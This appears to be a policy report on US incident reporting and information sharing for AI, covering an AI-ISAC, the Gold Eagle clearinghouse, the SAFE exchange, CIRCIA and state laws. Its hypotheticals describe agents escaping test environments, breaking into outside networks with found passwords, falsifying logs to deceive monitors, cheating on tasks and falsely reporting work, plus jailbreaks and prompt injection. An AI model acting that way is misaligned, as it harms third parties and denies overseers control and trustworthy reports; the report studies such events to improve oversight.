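Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and onto the internet, and engineers stop it before it touches anyone else's systems. Control failed without causing harm, so whether this is an incident depends on whose definition the developer uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) has one of the broader definitions, which includes events that "nearly cause" harm to people, property, rights or the public interest.

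| Source | What the definition requires | Does the harmless escape count? |
|---|---|---|
| Raunak and Cihon, "AI under attack" | Actual or imminent danger to security, without lawful authority | Unclear, for the reasons above |
| Raunak and Cihon, "misuse or malfunction" | Harm | No |
| Brennen | Unwanted or unexpected behavior that causes immediate or potential harm | Yes |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | Harm or near harm | Probably |
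| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's controls | Yes |

A definition based on harm excludes the agent's harmless escape and could also delay the response. Responders have to decide what to do before they know how much damage the agent has done. If it copied passwords during its ten-minute escape, the harm might come weeks later or not at all. Engineers who waited for proof of harm before declaring an incident could lose the time when containment works best.

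The October practices count the harmless escape as a full incident. They use "near-miss" for an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find working passwords for an outside service but reach the end of its session before using them. A developer and an agency that both promised to share near-misses could therefore mean quite different events.

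Near misses are worth collecting mainly because disasters are too rare to learn from quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. Harmless failures can show where controls are weak before a severe failure happens. Turri, who compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity, recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure as well as a confidential way to submit reports.

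If developers had to report every near miss, an agency could receive so many that it overlooked the serious ones. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities," so a company running thousands of tests might record near misses every day. Developers could instead share near misses with each other and formally report only events above a certain severity. That would require a common severity scale, which the agencies have not yet written.

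## Is there an AI-ISAC yet, and is a new center needed?

As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, the center does not appear to exist. There is no sign of a launch, a membership list or an opening date, and the last official update seems to be from February.

That update came from Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, who spoke at a technology industry conference on February 3. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through the government, according to Nextgov. He did not know of any timeline. Officials write such memos before they choose a course, so the center's basic design was still open six months after the plan.

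He did not want the government to create something too similar to what companies already had, Nextgov reported. He also feared that if the government got the center wrong, the industry would later set up what he called "a separate, parallel group," according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

Since then, the administration and industry have both started other projects that overlap with the AI-ISAC. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in June, and an alliance of technology companies proposed its own exchange for AI incidents in August. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure organizations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Andersen had become CISA's acting director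 by August, but it is unclear what happened to the memo.

On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story. A working AI-ISAC would have been an obvious place to send those reports.

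### Who would belong, and who would pay?

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, so it has no obvious set of members. The Action Plan describes sharing across critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests that banks, hospitals and utilities would belong. In February, however, Cybersecurity Dive described a center for the AI industry, in which AI companies would exchange information about threats and brief the government. Federal agencies would then warn everyone else about new phishing methods, autonomous malware or weaknesses in AI models.

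Developers and infrastructure companies see different parts of an attack. If a criminal uses a commercial model to break into a dozen companies, the developer may see all twelve attempts in one customer's account. Each victim sees only its own break-in, but it knows whether the attack worked and what the criminal took. A center without developers could still circulate warnings about such attacks, but it would have much more trouble explaining a weakness in a model or finding out whether anyone had fixed it.

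*Prepared not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends expanding information sharing with the AI industry, according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). An AI-ISAC could hardly expand that sharing unless AI companies were members or had an equivalent role.

Admitting both groups may make developers speak less freely in front of their customers. The Traffic Light Protocol offers a partial solution. Developers could discuss a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) under the RED label, then issue advice to hospitals and banks under GREEN once they had a defense. Restricting the early discussion would also make the jailbreak less likely to reach someone who wanted to use it.

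The government also has to decide who runs the center. Andersen told Nextgov that the most important thing was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. Companies might hesitate to share problems candidly with a center run by a federal department, especially if it could pass their reports to regulators. An industry-run center would probably get more candid reports, but it might leave out problems that embarrassed its largest members.

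Funding raises a similar problem. Most ISACs charge fees, which the large AI developers could easily afford, but if a few developers paid for most of the center, they might expect to influence its findings. Federal money would make it easier to admit small utilities and rural hospitals, but it can be withdrawn. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, lost federal funding in 2025. Those governments have since taken on more responsibility for their own cyber defense, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

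### The case for a new center

A weakness in a widely used model can affect hospitals, banks and law firms at once. With a single AI-ISAC, the model's developer could send all of them one warning and answer technical questions in one place.

The government and the developers also lack a regular way to establish facts together. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides had no shared account of the facts and made up the rules as they went. A center with technical staff whom both sides trusted might have tested the jailbreak and reported how much it let a user do. Officials could still have ordered the withdrawal, but both sides would have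 had the same evidence to discuss.

Hersman argues for an "AI threat fusion center" with a wider scope than the AI-ISAC. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to share unclassified information about them. But she finds no established channel between government and industry for biological threats, and much of what the government knows about who might misuse AI models is highly classified. A developer that does not know which techniques a hostile state is pursuing may not recognize them in its users' requests.

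This is a good argument for giving developers more intelligence about biological threats, but it does not directly support the center proposed in the Action Plan. The AI-ISAC is supposed to handle AI security threats to critical infrastructure, and ISACs depend on sharing information widely. Classified information about weapons would have to go to a few people with security clearances, perhaps through a separate group.

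### IT-ISAC's objection

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, responded to the Action Plan by arguing that the government did not need another organization. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or for customized malware. A center that looked only at AI would see only part of an attack, whereas existing centers consider all the threats their members face and rank them. They also know their sectors, which matters because the same malware might call for different defenses in a bank and a power plant.

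IT-ISAC added that nothing prevents the government from sharing intelligence on AI threats now, since trusted procedures for passing sensitive information to ISACs already exist. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Even so, its point about existing procedures is hard to rebut, because a new organization would not make agencies release any useful warnings they are holding back.

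For attacks carried out with AI, the evidence mostly supports IT-ISAC's position. CISA's November 2026 alert showed that attackers who use AI agents still rely on familiar methods, so warnings about them look like ordinary threat intelligence. A bank needs to know which addresses to block and which software to update, and its existing center can provide that information.

The objection is weaker when an AI system is the target. Unlike phishing, every widely used model has a developer that can work on a repair or cut off an abusive customer, so sharing information about a model's weaknesses works best when its developer takes part. Developers could do so without a new center by joining IT-ISAC and using the National Council of ISACs to reach other sectors. A special interest group for AI developers would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a new center, although it would need people who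 understand both how models fail and how hackers work.

Some existing centers already work with AI developers. In September 2026, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC started a pilot with OpenAI, SC Media reported. State and local governments in the pilot use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and prioritize risks. The pilot does not appear to involve OpenAI sharing information about weaknesses in its own models.

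IT-ISAC's argument barely applies to agent escapes, because it is about what "threat actors" do, and an escape may not involve any. An existing center could expand its remit to cover escapes, but its members would have to decide they wanted to hear about them.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Meanwhile, the administration has built Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave the secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form it. Gold Eagle launched on July 14, six weeks after the order. Neither the order nor the White House announcement mentions the AI-ISAC.

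Suppose someone uses an AI model to find a serious flaw in hospital pharmacy software. They can report it through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software checks whether the report is a duplicate and helps rank it. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center then decide whether to coordinate a private disclosure to the vendor. The clearinghouse is also supposed to tell hospitals how urgently they need to install the patch.

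Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) say that sending out these warnings could be the clearinghouse's most useful job. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can help vendors choose what to fix first. It can also suggest other protections when a company cannot easily patch its industrial equipment. Speed matters, since the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had working exploits.

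The same experts doubted that Gold Eagle could coordinate much of the search for flaws. Researchers around the world will keep looking wherever they like, and most will report to the software's maintainers first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. The White House said the clearinghouse uses the government's existing authorities and resources, which does not suggest a large new budget.

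Gold Eagle also has the duplication problem that Andersen wanted the AI-ISAC to avoid. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had all started their own projects to coordinate vulnerability reports. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, argued that the government should restaff CISA instead, because Congress had already given CISA this role. Critics also questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has close ties to banks but little experience working with the researchers who find flaws.

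The order creates another channel that could take over part of the AI-ISAC's work. It directs agencies to measure the hacking abilities of AI models in classified tests and to share the results with developers "as appropriate." It also sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This gives the government and the developers a reason to talk regularly about what a model can do, although hospitals and utilities would not necessarily learn what they discuss.

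The table compares the jobs an AI-ISAC might do with what the government has said about Gold Eagle.

| Possible AI-ISAC function | Does Gold Eagle take it over? |
|---|---|
| Warn infrastructure companies about software flaws that AI has found | Yes; this is its main purpose |
| Circulate signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses | Perhaps; the White House promises "threat and remediation information," but the known process handles flaws |
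| Share jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI models | Not clearly; the order refers only to software vulnerabilities |
| Share reports of agents exceeding their permissions | No |
| Bring developers and infrastructure companies together | Partly; the government has not named all the participants |

In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels, not through Gold Eagle. The government has not said how long participants must keep a finding secret or whether a software company can warn its own customers in the meantime, as Mayer Brown pointed out at the launch. The same questions would arise in an ISAC, but its members could settle them among themselves.

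Gold Eagle therefore weakens the case for an AI-ISAC that mainly handles software flaws. It does not fully cover weaknesses in models, and it covers agents that misbehave even less.

### How AI developers share information with one another

AI developers can share information without a government-sponsored center. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief describes developers sharing knowledge of specific risks, sometimes with help from cybersecurity experts, whose field has more experience with threat intelligence. A developer may also voluntarily brief the government about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from red-teaming, in which its staff attack their own model to find weaknesses. These exchanges can be informal, and the participants agree on what is useful to share.

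A small group of developers can discuss a jailbreak in detail because they all understand the technology and have a similar problem to fix. However, a bank whose chatbot is vulnerable to the same jailbreak is not included. Informal sharing also depends on each company's judgment about what its competitors should know, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has withheld.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, has proposed something closer to an ISAC for agent failures. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, alert affected organizations and look for controls that fail repeatedly. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the first draft.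 The alliance published the draft as a request for comments on August 4, when SAFE was not yet operating.

Under the draft, members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reported a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, the record of its steps, and the tools, permissions and passwords it used.

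SAFE would require members to report an incident even if the agent meant no harm or its developer had an innocent explanation. In the draft's example, a member would have to report an agent that attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation. This way, the victim can be warned without a long argument first about the agent's motives.

SAFE would cover the events that Gold Eagle omits, and its drafters want independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. If SAFE succeeds, the government might do better to support it than to launch its own center, which would be the kind of "parallel group" that Andersen feared, this time created by the government.

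### Would a company report its own model to its competitors?

A bank that warns its ISAC about an intruder is usually the victim, whereas a developer whose agent broke into another company would be reporting harm it caused. Competitors could use the incident to win customers, and the victim's lawyers might try to obtain the report. SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame, but as a private group it cannot promise that a court or regulator will do the same.

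Companies also worry about disclosing much less embarrassing information. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits just by sharing vulnerabilities with Gold Eagle, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, named industry participation as one of the clearinghouse's biggest possible challenges. The 2015 information-sharing act protects some kinds of sharing. However, ANCHOR-CI, the Department of Homeland Security's new forum for talks with infrastructure companies, lacks its predecessor's liability protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

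The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports. The Federal Aviation Administration gives pilots a further reason to use that system by generally waiving penalties for accidental violations they report promptly. SAFE has no comparable incentive. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies build the most capable agents, so their competitors could often guess which one had sent a report.

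Several developers disclosed agent escapes in the summer of 2026, but this is weak evidence that developers would also report near misses. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's network has to assume that the victim may notice and go public, whereas outsiders have no way of seeing a near miss. Near misses may be the most valuable reports of all, according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). An agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news, but another company's agent may try the same thing and succeed.

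An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggested requiring companies to report events such as deaths and infrastructure disruptions, while keeping reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. A center run by peers would then not have to police its members, and a developer could not hide a disaster by reporting it only to its competitors in confidence. Developers would probably still share few near misses unless they got useful reports in return, so a center might share reports only with members that contribute.

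An ISAC that did receive a report about a misbehaving agent could not handle it like an ordinary threat. As Krell told Muncaster, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." The behavior may not recur when engineers repeat the task, and another model may fail differently.

The center could still turn the report into a test. Suppose an agent finds a password that engineers left in its test environment and uses it to reach an outside service. The center could describe the setup to other developers, who would place a fake password in their own environments and see what their agents did with it. It could also recommend settings that keep real passwords away from agents, and write rules that alert engineers when an agent tries to log in somewhere unexpected. The Linux Foundation lists reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations among the things SAFE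 might publish.

Existing ISACs could also help companies identify an escaped agent from some of the ordinary traces it leaves. If the developer reported the internet addresses and accounts its agent had used, the ISACs could send them to their members, and a company that had mistaken the agent for a criminal could find a match in its records. The developer would have to send those details within hours to help with containment, but under SAFE's draft, the developer's first confidential report could arrive four business days later.

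## What must companies report about an AI incident, and what protects them when they share?

The deadlines in SAFE's draft would bind only the companies that join. Federal law sets no equivalent deadlines for AI developers, and no general federal rule requires them to report that their own models misbehaved. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported in November that only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Some industries must report to their own regulators. Since 2022, for example, banks have had to notify theirs of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours.

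California requires developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York will too, starting January 1, 2027. A federal reporting rule for infrastructure companies is more than a year overdue. The main law protecting companies that voluntarily share threat information expires on December 11, 2026.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act protects

A company that wants to warn others about a hacker may worry that monitoring its network would violate wiretap law, that swapping data with a competitor would look like collusion, and that a journalist could use a public-records request to get whatever the company sends to an agency. Congress addressed these worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act allows, but does not require, companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or with the federal government for a cybersecurity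 purpose.

The liability protection bars lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows the act's rules. One rule is that before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Department of Homeland Security runs a process for receiving indicators, and CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* ties the liability protection for sharing with the federal government to information sent through that process. A company that tells an official about an indicator informally may not have the same protection.

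The antitrust protection lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another investigate or stop a threat. It does not protect them if they also use their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers.

Indicators that companies give the government are also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A company does not give up attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection by sending them, and regulators may not use the indicators in an enforcement case against it.

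These protections cover only the act of sharing information. If a developer circulates the internet addresses its agent used in a break-in, the victim can still sue over the break-in, though not over the warning. A developer deciding whether to come forward may care much more about being sued over the break-in.

### Is a log of a model's misbehavior a "cyber threat indicator"?

Congress wrote the definition with hackers in mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including probing a system for weaknesses, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an intruder, and the harm an incident causes. The list also includes any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat," an action that "may result in an unauthorized effort to adversely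 impact" an information system or the data on it.

The definition does not mention a human attacker. A lawyer could argue that only a person can make an "effort," but several items on the list do not depend on that word. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help defeat a security control, regardless of who or what exploits it. "Malicious cyber command and control" means a method of unauthorized remote access or use, and the definition does not require malice.

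The log of an agent that got out of a test environment might contain the developer's prompt, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran, a password it found and the address of the outside server it entered. The commands, the address and the flaw that let the agent out would probably qualify, because another company could use them to recognize or prevent a similar incident. The prompt might qualify if nobody could understand the agent's method without it.

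The agent's reasoning is harder to fit under the "necessary" standard. Other developers would want to know whether the agent thought it was in a simulation, but this isn't necessary to describe how it got through the network filter. A cautious lawyer might therefore remove the part of the log that best explains the agent's behavior.

The act probably doesn't cover some kinds of misbehavior. An agent that cheats on a coding task, or tells a user that it finished work it never started, has not threatened the security of any system. It is also doubtful that the act covers a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin, because the act's "security control" protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system, while the chatbot's filter protects the public. Congress also excluded actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service. But a prompt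 injection that makes a hospital's assistant leak patient records clearly fits the definition.

An AI-ISAC would therefore handle some information that the act clearly protects and some that it may not. No court appears to have ruled on agent logs, so each developer's lawyers would have to decide what to send.

Companies that report to the government have another option. Under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, CISA can shield voluntary reports from public disclosure, as Mascellino noted. The program is based on a separate 2002 law, and its definition of protected information is wider in that it includes past operational problems related to an attack on infrastructure or to similar conduct that breaks the law or threatens public safety. A power company might use the program to report that an agent had disabled its control system. But the program does not protect a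 warning sent directly to a competitor, and an escape that never touched critical infrastructure might not qualify.

### Repeated expiry dates

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time. A stopgap funding law revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it through September 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also reports two lapses. Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, 2026, set the current expiration date of December 11, according to EconoTimes.

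Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense authorization bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Part of their argument is the threat from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The obstacle has been in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). No renewal appears to have passed by December 5.

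If the act lapses again, the protections will continue for information that companies shared beforehand. Companies could keep sharing, since most such exchanges were never clearly illegal, but their lawyers would have to check each one against older laws. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, expects that lawyers would effectively get a veto. ISACs can agree by contract with their members on who may see a warning, but a contract cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law. That exemption could matter more to AI developers than to most industries, because few companies build the most capable models and they compete fiercely.

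### CIRCIA, the overdue federal reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Neither requirement applies until CISA's final rule takes effect.

CISA published its proposed rule in the Federal Register in April 2024. The rule would cover an organization in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too large to count as a small business in its industry or if it meets criteria specific to its sector. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations.

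Under the proposal, a covered company would have to report a "substantial" cyber incident, which is one that leads to any of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's own systems
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or of the goods and services it provides
- unauthorized access to its systems or private data through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

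Unlike the general federal definition, CIRCIA leaves out near misses, because Congress required actual rather than imminent danger to a system.

AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but the largest AI developers would probably be covered anyway. Information technology is one of them, and these developers are well above the small-business limit. A smaller developer could be covered under the information technology sector's own test, which includes any company that knowingly provides information technology to the federal government.

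A covered developer would not have to report every escape, because CIRCIA concerns incidents that a company itself suffers. If an escaping agent damaged the developer's research servers, the developer might have a substantial incident. If all the damage occurred in another company's network, only that company would have one. The proposal also exempts good-faith security testing that a system's owner has specifically requested. A developer could use this exemption for a test on its own machines, but not for an escape into another company's network, because that company did not request the test.

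CIRCIA exempts companies' reports from FOIA and bars opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining them or using them as evidence. Regulators cannot base an enforcement case on a report alone. If a company does not report, CISA can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Justice Department. CISA may share what it learns from a subpoena with regulators and prosecutors, so a company has a good reason to report before it gets one.

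CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. It sent a draft to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the draft was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino. The final rule does not appear to have come out since. The draft is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October note from the law firm Wiley Rein, says it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule that matched their other reporting duties. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final rule could therefore cover fewer companies, or fewer incidents, than the 2024 proposal.

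CISA has meanwhile improved its form for voluntary reports. Since November 9, the agency has used it to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The victim of an escaped agent could reasonably choose "hacking techniques," but the agent's developer would have more trouble choosing. "Insider threat" is perhaps the closest match, since the agent began with legitimate access, but that answer might lead CISA's analysts to look for a disloyal employee.

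### ANCHOR-CI and the missing "liability protection"

Companies sometimes want to discuss a problem with officials before they have any indicators to send. They could do so in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006 and abolished in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industries then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government.

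On July 1, 2026, the department announced a replacement in the Federal Register, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It will run for two years at first, and CISA will approve its members. Besides councils for each sector, it can have regional and cross-sector councils, and councils for industries that span several sectors.

AI companies may now find it easier to take part. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that data center operators and advanced technology firms did not fit naturally into the old sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests that a cross-sector council could address AI threats, but no such council appears to exist yet.

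Industry's main complaint is the loss of CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Smart Cities Dive that executives had relied on those protections to discuss vulnerabilities candidly. In CyberScoop's *Sources*, a former Homeland Security official said CIPAC had protected "one-to-many" conversations among companies and agencies, while the 2015 act covers only "one to one" exchanges between a company and the government.

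CIPAC's own documents do not seem to provide that shield. The founding notice, DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), exempts the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory bodies to meet in public and release their papers. It does not grant immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims. The "significant litigation risk" it mentions was the risk of a legal fight over whether meetings could be closed. In a Q&A about the council, CISA (2024) also describes closed meetings without mentioning immunity, and warns that the records remain subject to FOIA, though some of its exemptions may apply.

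The official's account of the 2015 act is also doubtful, because the act covers sharing among private companies as well as with the government. The contrast may be a practical one, since a chief executive who describes a weakness aloud to several agencies and a dozen companies is not sending an indicator through the Homeland Security process. The company therefore could not be sure that the act protected it.

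ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption from the advisory committee law, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. So companies may have lost less than they think, unless they had further assurances in CIPAC's charter or the department's legal advice. Their doubts still matter, because a lawyer who believes the protection is gone will advise a client to say less. HSToday observed that the July notice also left the rules on meetings and records to later bylaws. Companies therefore cannot yet check exactly what they would be agreeing to.

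### What California and New York require of AI developers

The two state laws target developers, so they address misbehaving models more directly than any of the federal laws do. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that train "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely.

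SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident," which can happen in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

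A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

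These are high thresholds. SB 53's definition of loss of control is less strict than Gruetzemacher's, since an injury can be enough even if engineers regain control quickly. But if nobody is hurt, an agent can remain out of control for a week without meeting the third test. Only the fourth test covers behavior that has not yet harmed anyone, and it requires both deception and evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe.

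| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. Every frontier developer has the ordinary duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalty.

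Reports to California are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. It can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if it finds the federal rule at least as strict. SB 53 does not protect a developer from a lawsuit over the incident.

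No comparable federal standard exists yet. On November 12, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for developers' safety reports, but EconoTimes described only possible approaches and reported no adopted rule or new legal protection.

### One escape under each law

Imagine a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing how well a frontier model can hack. The agent leaves the test environment, logs in to a software company's network with a stolen password and copies some customer files. Engineers notice the next day and stop it. Nobody is hurt, the agent hides nothing from its developer, and the developer's own systems are undamaged. The software company is large enough for CIRCIA to cover it.

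| Law | Who must report? | To whom, and by when? | Would the federal government learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing act | Nobody; either company may share indicators | No deadline | Only if a company volunteers |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Nobody yet; once the rule is in force, the software company, if its loss is "substantial" | CISA, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Not through CIRCIA today; probably once the rule is in force |
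| ANCHOR-CI | Nobody | No deadline; a member could raise it at a council meeting | Only if a member raises it |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody | If it did qualify: California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only if California passed the report on |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably nobody | If it did qualify: New York's new office, within 72 hours | Not automatically |

So in December 2026 the developer could probably keep the whole event from the federal government without breaking any of these laws. If the files contained personal information, state data-breach laws might require the software company to notify its customers and a state official, but those laws do not generally require companies to notify CISA.

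CIRCIA would only partly help. The software company would report an unknown intruder, but the developer would not have to tell CISA that the intruder was its agent, because the developer would have had no substantial incident of its own.

SB 53 might apply if the agent also deceived its developer, for instance by falsifying the log that its monitors read. Even if a hacking test is bound to produce some trickery, the law excuses only deception that the test was designed to elicit, and this test was designed to measure hacking. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two companies with the same log could disagree in good faith.

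The duty to report is clearer when someone is injured. If the agent had shut down a hospital's systems and this had injured a patient, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control to California. The developer would have up to 15 days to report if the danger had passed, but under CIRCIA's rule the hospital would have only 72 hours to tell CISA that an unidentified intruder had attacked it.

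## Which federal body is in charge, and does it have the staff?

No federal law specifies which agency a developer should call about an escaped agent, and several could claim the case. Jay Clayton is the official most likely to take charge. He chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and is also director of national intelligence and acting national cyber director. In October 2026 the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and a Defense Department official is designing a reporting system. But the task force has no legal powers and no response teams. The FBI and CISA would still do the hands-on work, under the division of labor in Presidential Policy Directive 41, and CISA has lost about a third of its staff.

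The developer might not report the incident at all. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### What each agency could do

| Body | Likely role in an agent escape | Can it compel a developer to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Help victims secure their systems and warn other organizations | Not until CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, and then only if the developer has a reportable incident |
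| FBI | Investigate the break-in | Yes, with warrants and subpoenas, if it suspects a crime |
| NSA | Supply intelligence and technical analysis | No |
| CAISI | Test the model | No |
| National cyber director | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | No |
| Defense Department | Receive early warnings, once its reporting system exists | Not directly |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate the developer's conduct afterward | Yes, with formal demands for information |

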